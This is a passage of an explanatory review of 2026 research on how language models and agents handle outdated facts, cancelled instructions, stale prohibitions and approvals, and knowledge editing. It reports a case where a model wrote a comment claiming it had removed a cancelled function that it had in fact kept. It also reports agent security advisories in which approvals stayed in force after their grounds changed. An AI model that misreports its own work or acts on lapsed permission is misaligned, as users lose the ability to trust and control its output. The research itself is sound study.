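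Telling the model to ignore the old values barely helped. Wang and Sun inserted an instruction late in the stream to forget all previous updates to a particular key. At 100 values per key, the instruction changed accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it lowered accuracy for GPT-4.1 mini. Errors also shifted toward the values just before the instruction, as if the instruction had drawn attention to them. In another version, models first had to say which part of the stream mattered. They correctly said that the answers were at the end, but their answers were no more accurate. Models that write out their reasoning before answering also did no better than their ordinary counterparts in three of four comparisons.

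Pretending that the task had ended worked better. The researchers added an invented exchange to the stream, in which a user asked for the current values, the assistant supplied them, and a new request introduced the remaining pairs. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 values per key as it normally did at 30 to 45. But the reset reduces the influence of everything before it, including information that is still current. If the office assistant were reset on 10 May, it might stop using Arden but also fail to send large orders to Priya.

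### The first value and the latest value

The overwriting test shows that old values interfere with new ones. New values can also interfere with old ones, which psychologists call retroactive interference. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, measured both effects in 39 models by using the same streams and asking for the first value of each of 46 categories in one test and the latest value in the other.

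Average accuracy on the first value was 94% with 3 values per category, 96% with 50 and 25% with 300. Accuracy on the latest value also started at 94% but fell to 3%. All 39 models scored higher overall on the first value, by an average of 1.73 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. An assistant with this weakness would be better at naming the office's first supplier than its current one.

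The overall score combines accuracy at every level into one number, with a maximum of about 188. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Score for the first value | Score for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |

Claude 4.5 Opus did almost equally well on both questions, so not every language model has a large gap between them. However, some of the figures look unreliable, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any one model's score. GPT-5 and o1 have the same score for the first value, even though GPT-5's accuracy fell to 38% at 300 values and o1's stayed at 100%. Llama 3.2 3B supposedly scored 0% on the first value with 3 values per category and 76% with 300, which suggests a problem with the format of its answers.

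Chattaraj and Raj describe the pattern as the reverse of the usual human one, because when people learn pairs of items in experiments, new pairs generally disrupt old ones more than the other way round. They did not test people, and they note that the human result depends on the type of experiment. After a lot of earlier learning, older material can interfere more than newer material in people too. People might therefore show the same pattern on this test, where the model reads 299 old values before the current one.

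When models got the latest value wrong, 56% of their errors were earlier values from the right category, 42.5% were responses with no value, and 0.2% were invented values. This conflicts with Wang and Sun's finding that models invented answers at the highest levels. The two teams tested different models, and the 0.2% combines errors from all levels, which may hide an increase at the highest ones.

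A language model that checked the answers found no sign of doubt in more than 97% of wrong retrievals. The errors are easier to spot than this figure suggests, because by the paper's counts the tested model gave no value in about 45% of them, and a user would probably notice a missing answer. Errors in which a model states an old value as if it were current are more dangerous.

### What happens inside the model

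Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, investigated whether models lose the newer value or fail to select it. They first confirmed that old values caused the errors. When a text repeatedly changed one variable, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave 333 wrong answers, 331 of which were old values of that variable. GPT-4o made errors when there were 64 old values, but made none on equally long texts with no replacements.

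They then tested the models on conversations in which users changed their preferences, and used the results to train a probe to identify the current preference from 21 candidates. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's internal activity. Even when Qwen answered with an old preference, the probe gave the current one an average probability of 85%, compared with 3% to 6% for probes trained on scrambled labels. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result. The newer fact was still present in the model, although a probe cannot show that the model was using it.

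Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to weight every earlier position in the text as they produce each word. Positions with more weight have more influence on the next word. Guo and colleagues looked at how Qwen divided its attention between the old values and the current one. The share going to old values was 19 percentage points higher when Qwen answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

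This is only a correlation, so they also paired each failed run with a successful one and copied parts of the successful run's internal state into the failed run. The two runs differed in how strongly the model preferred the current value, and copying the parts that attention uses to locate the old values closed about half of that gap. Copying the corresponding parts for the current value made the result worse. This is good evidence that competition from old values helps cause the error, at least in the simple overwriting task they used.

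A little mathematics shows how old values can win even when the model favours the current one. Suppose that the current value has attention score s₁, each of k old values has score s₀, and the difference s₁ − s₀ is d. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the current value's share is

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + k exp(s₀)) = 1 / (1 + k exp(−d))

Suppose also that the model copies each value with a probability equal to its share, a simplification Guo and colleagues use in their analysis. If d = 3, the current value has about 20 times the weight of any single old value. The model then answers correctly 80% of the time with 5 old values, 50% with 20 and 9% with 200. Accuracy plotted against the logarithm of k gives an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle, much like the decline in the overwriting test. Real models have many layers and can do more than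 copy, so the formula illustrates the problem but cannot predict a particular model's accuracy.

Marking a value as old does not always stop this competition. In one conversation, a user who now prefers to learn by reading says that "visual" was an earlier choice and is no longer current. When the researchers moved such a message closer to the question, Qwen's rate of old-value answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old values with the message in either position. Something similar to Qwen's result may have happened in the warehouse fire experiments, where a denial that named the false detail may also have brought it to mind. A small model could be more likely to answer "Arden" if a note saying "Arden is no longer our supplier" comes just before the question.

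### A remedy modelled on sleep

If old values attract too much attention, one remedy is to reduce their weight. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) proposes SleepGate, a system inspired by the theory that the brain weakens some connections during sleep and consolidates others. SleepGate works on the cache, where a transformer stores the results of processing earlier text so that it can attend to them later.

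SleepGate goes through the cache periodically. It flags an entry when a later one seems to concern the same subject, and a small neural network then gives each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1. The system adds 5 ln r to the entry's attention score. An entry with r = 1 is unaffected, while one with r = 0.01 has its attention score lowered by about 23, which cuts its weight by a factor of about ten billion. The design can also consolidate related entries into summaries, a step inspired by the theory of sleep, but the version used in the experiments left this out.

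Xie tested SleepGate on streams in which a single key had up to 30 values:

| Number of values | Accuracy with SleepGate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% |
| 2 | 99.0% |
| 5 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 97.0% |
| 15 | 73.5% |
| 20 | 30.5% |
| 30 | 16.5% |

None of the five alternatives did better than 18% at any level. The ordinary transformer is a poor baseline for a test of interference, because it was right only 8% of the time even when there was just one value and nothing to forget. SleepGate's 82.5% at that level must also come from something other than suppressing old values, perhaps the differences in training.

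Xie suggests two reasons for the collapse beyond 10 values. The first is that the 29 old entries still attract some attention after the reduction, but at a ten-billionth of their normal weight, their combined effect would be negligible. The second, more plausible reason is that the system cannot tell so many similar entries apart and suppresses the wrong ones. The transformer had only 793,000 weights, hundreds of times fewer than the smallest model in the overwriting test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work in a full-sized model.

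This version of SleepGate leaves old entries in the cache, so switching off the reduction could in principle let the model answer questions about superseded values. The experiments did not test this, and the training rewarded the system only for retrieving current values.

### Newer models and longer logs

Some newer models can handle simple overwriting without a special remedy. Guo and colleagues gave models 36 texts, each with 256 old values of one variable. GPT-4o answered with an old value for 32 of them, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. GPT-5 did much worse in the 39-model comparison, but that test had 46 categories, so GPT-5 may cope well with one changing fact and still struggle with dozens.

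More recent models still often failed on complicated histories. The researchers wrote warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, and asked the models what a particular slot contained. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although 9 of Opus's responses stopped at the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given a snapshot of the final state.

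Some of these failures may come from errors in tracking changes rather than from using an old fact in place of a new one. A log of moves may not include the final contents of a slot, so the model has to work them out by following thousands of steps. A mistake at any step can produce a wrong answer, even if the model always uses newer information over older. Ordinary software can track the moves exactly, which is a good reason to give the model the result instead of the log.

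Some logs contained operations that took effect only if a later line confirmed them. Opus 4.8 answered 12 of 17 questions about these logs correctly. When the logs stated each effect at the point where it happened, the model answered 16 of 17 correctly. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that the current state is harder to track when operations depend on a later line.

### Old notes with new dates

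A larger model can be better at rejecting an old note but easier to mislead about the note's age. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested four versions of Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. In one scenario, the model had to book a meeting. A current calendar entry gave Room B, and an old note in memory gave Room A. They scored the model's action against a fixed answer, so they did not need a language model as a judge.

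When the old note was plain, the smallest model followed it 19% of the time and the other three almost never did. The researchers then made the note look increasingly credible, for example by giving it a more recent date. When the note looked most credible, the 8-billion-weight model followed it every time and the smallest followed it 63% of the time.

A further experiment separated the effect of the date from the effects of the note's label, source and position. Dating the old note later than the calendar entry increased reliance on it by 26 percentage points in the smallest model and 56 in the largest. A difference of one day was enough to increase reliance. The larger models could read the dates correctly, so they had not simply overlooked them.

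The larger models seem to have applied a reasonable rule to a false date. Following a note that is newer than a calendar entry is often sensible, because someone may have changed the room without updating the calendar. Accurate dates are therefore especially important in a memory store. If the office assistant copies the Arden note into a new summary on 12 May and gives it that day's date, a model that trusts dates may go back to ordering from Arden.

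### Changes that nobody announces

The overwriting tests give each new value explicitly. In the STALE benchmark, Chao and colleagues tested whether models notice a change that the user never announces. Each of its 400 scenarios contains an earlier message that supports a belief and a later one that, given common knowledge, makes that belief untenable. The user never says, between those messages or afterwards, that the belief is out of date.

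Half of the scenarios contain direct conflicts, in which both messages concern the same attribute, as with the user who moves from Seattle to Portland. The other half contain propagated conflicts, in which a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as when a broken leg makes cycling to work impossible. Language models wrote the scenarios, and members of the research team reviewed and edited them. The two messages appear in a history of 50 conversations totaling about 150,000 tokens (words and parts of words).

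Each scenario comes with a present question, a stale-premise question and a request for action, making 1,200 questions in all. Chao and colleagues call these "state resolution", "premise resistance" and "implicit policy adaptation". The request for action mentions neither the old fact nor the new one, so the model has to infer that the change matters.

The table gives the percentage of questions that each system answered correctly.

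| System | Present: direct | Present: propagated | Stale premise: direct | Stale premise: propagated | Action: direct | Action: propagated | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
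| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result of any existing model, though CUPMem, a prototype memory store that the same team built on GPT-4o mini, reached 68.0%. Gemini recognised 92% of direct conflicts when the question asked about them, but when a user had overlooked the change, it objected to only 30% of the stale premises. Most systems did worse on propagated conflicts than on direct ones. Propagated conflicts require the same kind of inference as connecting the noon deadline with Arden.

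### Finding the new fact and using it

To look for the cause of these failures, Chao and colleagues measured attention in two Qwen3.5 models. When the models processed a question, they attended more to both the old and the new conversation than to neighbouring conversations. But they attended little to the old conversation while processing the new one. This suggests that the models did not reconcile the two facts before the question arrived, and had to select between them at that point.

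On requests for action, correct answers tended to occur with relatively more attention to the new conversation, particularly in the middle layers. Each group had at most 20 cases, and the researchers did not test whether changing the attention changed the answers. They also left out stale-premise questions because the models got too few right to compare. The result is consistent with the interventions by Guo and colleagues, but those used simpler tasks and different models, so they cannot establish what causes the failures on STALE.

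Chao and colleagues ran LightMem, a memory store for agents, with GPT-4o mini and checked the 20 memories it retrieved for each question. For stale-premise questions, those memories included the new evidence in 77.5% of cases, yet 99.0% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. An old memory ranked first for 84.5% of these questions, perhaps because the questions described the old situation.

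One user had lived in Seattle and later described settling into a new place in Austin. When asked directly, the system answered that the user had moved to Austin. A later request for neighbourhood resources was based on the assumption that the user still lived in Seattle. The old Seattle memory ranked first and the best Austin memory tenth, and the answer began with advice about Seattle.

Part of the problem arose when LightMem stored the new evidence. In 60.5% of cases, the three existing memories it retrieved for comparison included the old evidence. It classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. Most of them therefore stayed in the store beside the new evidence, with nothing to show which was current.

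The memory store may not be the only cause of the wrong answers. GPT-4o mini also got every stale-premise question wrong without LightMem, even with both the old and the new conversation in its context window. A model that almost never challenges a user's premise will fail such questions however well its memory works. LightMem did better on requests for action, which did not suggest the old fact, but 78.6% of its answers still failed when the retrieved memories included the new evidence.

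### How far the STALE results can be trusted

The low scores on STALE are for implied changes and do not measure how well models handle changes that users state plainly. GPT-5's perfect score on 36 simple overwriting texts shows how different the two tasks can be. STALE also excludes scenarios in which the conflict was judged too obvious, so its cases are harder than a random sample of users' conversations would be.

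Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the first drafts of the benchmark's questions, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers. This could have favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored well ahead of the other existing models. To check the grading, people marked 240 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They agreed with the automatic grader on 95.8% of them (96.7% for Gemini and 95.0% for GPT-5.4). Disagreement on about 5% of answers cannot explain the gap of almost 40 percentage points between the two models. Gemini 3.1 Pro could still have had an advantage from the wording of the questions, although people reviewed those too.

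Some of the supposed invalidations are debatable. In one example, a user says they have adjusted to how people live in Portland. Later they mention that hot, dry weather has driven a bark scorpion into the house. Chao and colleagues treat this as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland. But someone on holiday in the desert could write the same message, and an assistant would then be wrong to change their home address.

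The broken leg is a clearer case, but the cycling habit is closer to dormant than superseded, since the user may start riding again once the leg heals. The researchers allowed for this by choosing question dates on which the new situation should still apply. The bicycle maintenance plan is harder to defend as an example, because a bicycle may need maintenance before its owner can ride again. A helpful answer might offer the plan and mention the leg.

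In the scorpion case, a careful assistant would keep Portland on record as the user's home and ask whether they had moved. That should be enough for the present question, because the grading rules allow an answer that recognises the old belief may no longer hold. The same caution could fail on a request for action, because the rules don't allow answers that are too vague or generic.

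## Experiments on withdrawn instructions and outdated constraints

The users in STALE never say that their circumstances have changed, but people usually withdraw an instruction openly. A model that carries on after reading "you no longer need to do this" has the information it needs to stop, so the problem lies in how it uses that information.

### Cancelled requirements in code

Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, tested whether language models drop a programming requirement after the user cancels it. The benchmark, RELAPSE-Code, uses 67 Python tasks from HumanEval, a standard collection of programming problems. In each script, the user sets a task and then adds two, five or eight requirements. Each requirement asks the model to define an extra helper function with a particular name, such as "audit_log" or "sanitize_args", and says that the function can be empty. In some scripts,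 the user then asks for something unrelated, such as a note on how long the program takes to run. Finally, the user cancels the second requirement by name, leaving the others in force, and the model writes its solution.

Empty functions are useful for this test because the task gives the model no reason to write them. If "sanitize_args" appears in the solution, it almost certainly came from the cancelled message.

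Cancelling a requirement normally leaves the model free to do what was required, just as lifting the ban on Dale leaves the assistant free to buy elsewhere. The scripts remove this ambiguity by adding an instruction not to define the function any more.

A program then parses the solution and looks for a definition of the cancelled function. If the program finds one that no requirement still in force calls for, Zhu counts a "behavioral relapse". A comment such as "sanitize_args removed as requested" does not count, because it is a true statement about the past and doesn't change what the code does. A program that only searched for the name would penalise this comment, much as a badly designed test might penalise the office assistant for saying that Arden used to supply the paper.

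The model's account of its work can't safely replace this check. In one solution, the model defined the cancelled function "helper_check" and wrote in a comment that it had removed the function. Such comments also misled people. A human rater and the program disagreed about four of 182 solutions, and a closer look showed that the rater had missed the definition each time.

The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, relapsed.

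| Requirements added | Cancelled immediately | Cancelled after unrelated messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 40.3% |

The user cancels only one requirement in every script, so the increase comes from the number of similar requirements around it. With eight requirements, the model has to write seven functions with arbitrary names and leave out the eighth. Zhu did not investigate the cause inside the model, but suggests that the model may be copying a pattern from earlier in the text.

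Two stronger models from different companies, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, had no relapses in 600 and 594 solutions respectively. Their true relapse rates could still be as high as about 0.5%.

The experiment found no sign of a relapse in the usual sense, where the model stops following a cancelled requirement for a while and then starts again. The rate was already 23.3% right after the cancellation and did not detectably change over up to eight further turns. The model also had no earlier behavior to return to, because the scripts contain only the user's messages and the model writes one solution at the end. Zhu treats the requirements as adopted because the model met 98.3% of those still in force. In ordinary use, an assistant may already have written "audit_log" in several answers before the user cancels it. The problem could be worse there than in RELAPSE-Code because those answers give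 the assistant more examples to copy.

### The effect of one requirement

A model may meet a requirement that had no influence on it. To separate influence from coincidence, Zhu compares solutions written from the full specification with solutions written from a copy in which neutral text replaces one requirement. Let S be the full specification, C the requirement, and S ⊖ C the copy. Then

A = P(the solution meets C | S)

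B = A − P(the solution meets C | S ⊖ C)

Suppose the model defines "audit_log" in 95% of solutions when the requirement is present and in 1% when neutral text replaces it. B is 0.94, so the requirement is responsible for nearly all of the compliance. Now suppose another requirement is to use only Python's standard library, and the model does so 95% of the time with the requirement and 94% without it. B is 0.01, because the model would have done the same thing anyway. If A and B are both low, the requirement is in the text but has no effect, and Zhu calls it "inert".

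A cancelled requirement should have a B close to zero, because a model that has taken the cancellation into account will leave the function out whether or not it can still read the original request.

The neutral text has the same length and position as the requirement it replaces, so the rest of the specification stays where it was. Deleting the requirement instead can give a different answer. When Zhu compared replacement with deletion on ten requirements, the two methods agreed on six, which was no better than chance. Ten is a small sample, but the result suggests that experiments may be misleading when they measure a record's influence by removing it.

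Zhu also tested the measure on 60 administrative sentences that had nothing to do with code. Their average effect was close to zero, as expected. Individual estimates were as high as 0.3, which is about the scatter one would expect from ten pairs of solutions per sentence. Zhu had decided beforehand to treat any B between −0.2 and 0.2 as no effect, and the test gave no reason to change that range.

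These measurements can also identify conversations at risk of relapse before the model gives its solution. Given one conversation that led to a relapse and one that did not, the risk score was higher for the first about 90% of the time. But each diagnosis took an average of 21 samples, and the whole procedure used about 15 times as many tokens as solving the task, which is more compute than it takes to prevent the relapse.

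### Removing the cancelled text

Zhu's system, ReBIND, keeps every requirement in a ledger, together with a program that can check it. When a requirement is cancelled, the ledger keeps a tombstone, which is a record of the cancellation. Before the model starts work, ReBIND writes a new specification containing the task and a numbered list of the requirements still in force. The model reads this specification instead of the conversation, so the cancelled requirement stays in storage but is no longer in the context the model works from.

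Zhu compared this with two systems that check each solution and prompt the model to try again if it fails. All three used Qwen3-8B with the same limits on tokens and attempts.

| Method | Relapse rate |
|---|---|
| Check and retry, with no record of cancellations | 25.0% |
| Check and retry, using the ledger | 2.5% |
| Compile the requirements in force | 0.0% |

In the main reported result, compilation reduced relapse by 19.2 percentage points compared with the first method (95% confidence interval 13.4 to 25.1). The reduction is smaller than 25 percentage points because it includes only matched pairs in which both methods produced a solution the program could score.

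This comparison is biased toward compilation, because a checker with no record of cancellations cannot detect a relapse. When the checker used the ledger, retrying removed most of the problem, and compilation improved on it by only 1.2 points in matched pairs. Most of the benefit therefore came from having an accurate list of what was still in force. The zero is also unsurprising, because a model that never reads the name "sanitize_args" is very unlikely to invent it.

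In a later comparison, 6.0% of the solutions from compiled specifications were not readable as code, against 0.2% of those from the original conversation. Delivering a finished task from a compiled specification also took about one and a half times as many tokens.

In practice, keeping the ledger correct is the harder problem. The user in RELAPSE-Code cancels one requirement by name, but a real user might write "let's keep it simpler from now on". If the program then marks the wrong requirement as cancelled, the model will never receive a requirement that still applies. The model can't correct the mistake because it no longer has the conversation.

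A cheaper remedy is to leave the conversation alone and add a one-sentence reminder. Zhu tested three versions:

| What the model reads | Relapse rate |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 13.5% |
| The conversation and an irrelevant note | 14.0% |
| The conversation and a note that the requirement has been revoked | 8.7% |
| The conversation and a note to define no unnecessary helper functions | 4.7% |
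| The compiled specification | 0.0% |

The second note, a tombstone in the prompt, recorded that the requirement had ended. Although the user had already cancelled the requirement in the conversation, adding the tombstone lowered the relapse rate by 4.8 points, about a third of the reduction from compilation. The irrelevant note was about as long and had no detectable effect, so the improvement came from the tombstone's content. The evidence is fairly weak because one of the statistical checks gave a borderline result. The third note worked better, perhaps because it also included instructions on what to do.

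By contrast, Guo and colleagues found that moving a message about an outdated preference closer to the question made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to answer with that preference. They only told the model that the preference was no longer current, while Zhu's tombstone also included an instruction to follow the latest requirements. This may explain the different results, but the models and tasks also differed.

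RELAPSE-Code covers only Python, with scripts in Chinese and functions that do nothing. The stronger models' perfect scores suggest that they can handle a clear cancellation in a short conversation, but don't show what happens when the cancellation is outside the conversation. For example, Shen and colleagues found that withdrawn policies could still steer agents when a memory store returned a policy's text without its status.

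### A prohibition that agents seldom checked

Sometimes an agent can discover a withdrawal only by looking for it. Kazuki Nakayashiki studied this problem in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*. The agent in the main scenario works for a declining company. It inherits six one-line memories and can look up the sources of two of them before it acts. According to one memory, a targeted discount had some success but later lost the company customers, and the company must not use it again.

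The memory of the prohibition comes from a source dated day 31. On day 68, a newer record withdraws the prohibition, but nobody updates the memory. On day 76, the agent chooses which two sources to look up. On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices for the second time, and the agent has to choose one of five actions, the most tempting of which is a discount.

Anyone who looks up the source of the prohibition in the archive also gets the newer record that withdraws it and a statement of which record is current. The agent can miss the withdrawal only if it uses both checks on other memories.

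Nakayashiki tested six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models checked the memory containing the prohibition in 20.1% of 900 episodes, less often than the 33% expected from choosing two memories at random. When neutral text replaced the bad outcome and the prohibition in that memory, they checked it in 66.9% of episodes. Stating the prohibition therefore made the agents less likely to verify it, though the experiment does not establish why. An earlier study by the same author found that agents tend to check memories that support their existing plan, so an agent that has ruled out a discount may skip the memory about it.

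In 150 of the episodes, someone had withdrawn the prohibition and the agent made both checks itself. The agent followed the outdated memory in 77.3% of these. It chose the discount in all 32 episodes where it looked up the newer record, but in only 2 of the 118 where it did not.

Nakayashiki then reassigned one of the two checks to the prohibition's source. Decisions matching the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, an increase of 74.0 percentage points. When the source confirmed the prohibition, the same change shifted the total by only 0.7 points. The agents were therefore responding to the record's contents and did not treat an extra check as permission to use the discount.

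Further experiments gave similar results:

| Experiment | Correct with the agent's own checks | Correct with one check redirected | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 | 74.0 |
| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 | 72.7 |
| Choice of a supplier | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 | 73.3 |
| Original scenario, ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 | 62.0 |

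The first version of the supplier scenario gave a smaller increase, 61.3 points. Its text wrongly said that the existing contract would expire in three days, although a new supplier needed six weeks to get started. Most of the agents that saw the newer record but refused to switch mentioned this deadline. The table shows the corrected version. All these experiments are by one author, so independent replication would be valuable.

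The benefit varied between models because some already checked the prohibition without help. Claude Sonnet 5 checked it in most episodes of the original experiment and gained only 16 points, while the largest gain was 96. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked it every time in the corrected supplier scenario, so it could not improve.

The agents' success after seeing the newer record contrasts with the STALE results, where GPT-4o mini usually answered incorrectly even when its retrieved memories included the new evidence. It probably helped that the current record was explicitly identified in the archive, while in STALE the model had to infer what was current from a remark about something else. Nakayashiki's models were also newer.

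### Whether the agents made a mistake

The agents had no way of telling that this prohibition had ended, so the 77.3% figure does not prove that they checked the wrong memories given what they knew. A check is most useful where an error is both likely and harmful, and the scenarios don't show how often real prohibitions go out of date. Nakayashiki wrote the withdrawal into the scenario and knew which source to redirect the check to. The 74-point increase is therefore an estimate of what better checking could achieve, and an agent without that knowledge could not use the same method.

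The agents' error was also the more cautious one, since obeying a ban that has ended usually does less harm than ignoring one that still applies. Once the ban had ended, the scoring counted only the discount as correct, but the agents were allowed to choose something else. A few that had read the newer record did so for reasons unrelated to the old ban.

Deleting the prohibition from the memory would have been a poor solution. When the prohibition was missing from the memory but still in force, agents chose the discount in 32 of 150 episodes, even though they checked the memory's source much more often.

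### Choosing what to check

Agents can find more withdrawals if they are allowed more checks. With one check, agents looked up the prohibition in 5.3% of episodes. This rose to 17.0% with two checks, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four. Choosing at random would have given 17%, 33%, 50% and 67%. The agents therefore neglected the prohibition when checks were scarce, but did not avoid it altogether. An agent with thousands of memories could check only a small fraction of them, so scarcity is the more realistic case.

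Adding dates to memories did not measurably increase how often agents checked the prohibition. In another experiment, each memory showed the date of its latest source record, and three of the six memories had a source newer than the memory itself. The dates changed the share of agents that checked the prohibition by −4.0 points (95% confidence interval −11.3 to 3.3). A newer date showed that a source had changed but not whether the change affected the decision.

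Agents did much better with a one-sentence rule to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the actions they were considering. The rule did not name the memory in question. Three of the six memories now contained such a limit, and one of these was outdated. With two checks, correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. A rule to prefer the oldest memories made no difference, so the improvement did not come simply from giving the agents a rule.

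This test was easier than the perfect score suggests. An agent that followed the rule and picked two of the three limits at random would have found the outdated one two-thirds of the time. With only one check, the rule raised the share of agents that found it from 0.3% to 43.7%, compared with 33% for a random choice. Two of the six models did worse than chance. The outdated limit also applied to the tempting action, so a rule that favoured relevant limits was likely to lead the agent to it. If the outdated limit had applied to a less tempting action, the agent might have used both checks on limits that were still valid.

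A designer could borrow from leases and give each prohibition a review date, so that the choice isn't left to the agent. The assistant would have to check the ban on Dale on that date, and the ban would stand unless the check showed that someone had lifted it.

### Obeying a withdrawal but revealing what it removed

A model can act correctly on a withdrawal and still cause harm by mentioning it where the wrong person may read it. Suppose an employee asks a model to write to Brook about a missed delivery, then tells it to leave out that Priya was in hospital. The model deletes that detail from the draft and adds, "I've removed the mention of Priya's hospital stay." If the employee forwards the whole reply, Brook learns what the employee wanted to keep private.

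Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, call such a statement a revision trace. They identified 26,753 revision requests in three public collections of conversations with AI assistants and found a trace in 8.8% of the replies. Traces were much more common after withdrawals than after replacements (36.8% versus 5.4% of replies in the largest collection). Many traces were probably harmless or helpful, since users often want to know what the assistant has changed.

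To measure the harm, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 writing tasks in which a user withdraws a known item before the document goes to someone else. They tested six models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on each task in two forms: a conversation and an agent task with a folder of files. After a withdrawal, 56.9% of conversation replies and 50.3% of agent replies contained a trace of the withdrawn item. Many traces were vague, such as "I removed that one". An automated reader that saw only the reply could identify the item in 13.7% of conversations and 13.4% of agent tasks.

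The trace caused most of this disclosure. Deleting the sentence with the trace reduced the number of replies that revealed the item from 303 of 1,239 to 24. Deleting an unrelated sentence of similar length reduced it only to 293.

An instruction to leave an item out prompts some traces of it even when the user never asked for the item, and an earlier request for it adds more. A trace appeared in 35.6% of replies when the instruction was there from the start, 48.7% when it came in the last message, and 64.6% when the user first asked for the item and then withdrew the request. The reader could identify the item in 5.9% of replies to a late instruction and 14.7% of replies to a withdrawal.

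Warning four of the models that the recipient would see the entire reply reduced the share of replies with a trace from 59.8% to 36.4%. An instruction to return only the document reduced it to 27.5%. Most traces were in the remarks before or after the document. Only 4.6% of the documents in conversations and 13.8% of those from agents contained one, so a program that sends just the document would prevent many disclosures.

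Zhang and colleagues also tested a filter that deletes sentences about the edit before the reply goes out. With the filter, the reader could identify the withdrawn item in 1.3% of conversations and 3.1% of agent tasks. But the filter used the benchmark's list of names for each withdrawn item, and an ordinary assistant would need another source for that list. A ledger with tombstones could supply it, as long as the ledger stayed private.

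RELAPSE-Code would not count a revision trace as a failure, because the model has stopped doing what the user cancelled. However, a trace that is useful to one reader can leak information to another. The office manager may need to know that the assistant removed the hospital stay from the letter, but Brook should not. A tombstone therefore needs to limit who can read it, as well as state that the instruction no longer applies.

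### Approvals that outlast their grounds

An outdated approval is usually more dangerous than an outdated prohibition, because the agent does something it is no longer allowed to do. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports 17 security advisories for since-fixed problems in three deployed agent products. Five of them involved approvals that stayed in effect after the facts they were based on had changed.

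Research has paid little attention to this problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between tasks. It classified 269 as dealing with retrieval but only 72 as dealing with authority, defined as what permits stored information to influence an action. Only 27 included a way to roll back decisions based on faulty information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took.

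A paper about granting permission also counts as dealing with authority, so these figures do not directly measure work on revocation. In their discussion of permissions, Ding and colleagues found ways to grant and check a permission, but almost none to revoke it while an agent is running or to let it expire with age. They also found few ways to establish afterwards whether a permission was still current when the agent acted on it.

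The survey does not cover the whole field, and deciding which topics a paper covers involves judgement. A second person classified a sample of 236 works and agreed reasonably well, but not perfectly, with the original classifications. Because the researchers searched specifically for work on authority, deletion and rollback, their figures are more likely to overstate its share than to understate it. Interest is growing, with the share of works on forgetting, auditing or rollback rising from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

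## Experiments on changing a model's weights: editing, unlearning and keeping the past answer

A ledger can keep a cancelled requirement out of the text a model reads, but it can't remove a fact the model learned in training, because that fact is in the weights. Retraining a large model every time a city changes its mayor would cost far too much, so researchers have looked for ways to change single facts in a trained model, an approach they call knowledge editing or model editing.

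### How an edit overwrites a fact

Researchers who study editing usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Toronto, head of government, John Tory). Tory held the post until 15 February 2023, and Olivia Chow took office on 12 July. If a model learned that Tory holds the post, an edit should change its answer to "Olivia Chow".

The best-known editing methods first locate a fact and then change it. *PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) located facts with causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the words that name the subject, which makes the right answer less likely. The third keeps the noise but restores one internal state to its value from the first run, to measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers. In Llama 3 8B, it recovered most when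 the restored state was at the last word of the subject in layers 4 to 8. The recovery came mainly from the MLP, the part of each layer that processes each position in the text separately.

To change the fact, the editor treats this part of the layer as a lookup table. The model's state at the word "Toronto" supplies a key, a list of numbers k. The layer's weights form a matrix W, which turns the key into another list of numbers, the value v = Wk. Later layers use this value to produce the answer. The editor searches for a value v* that leads the model to answer "Olivia Chow", and then adjusts W so that k returns v*. The simplest adjustment is

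W′ = W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

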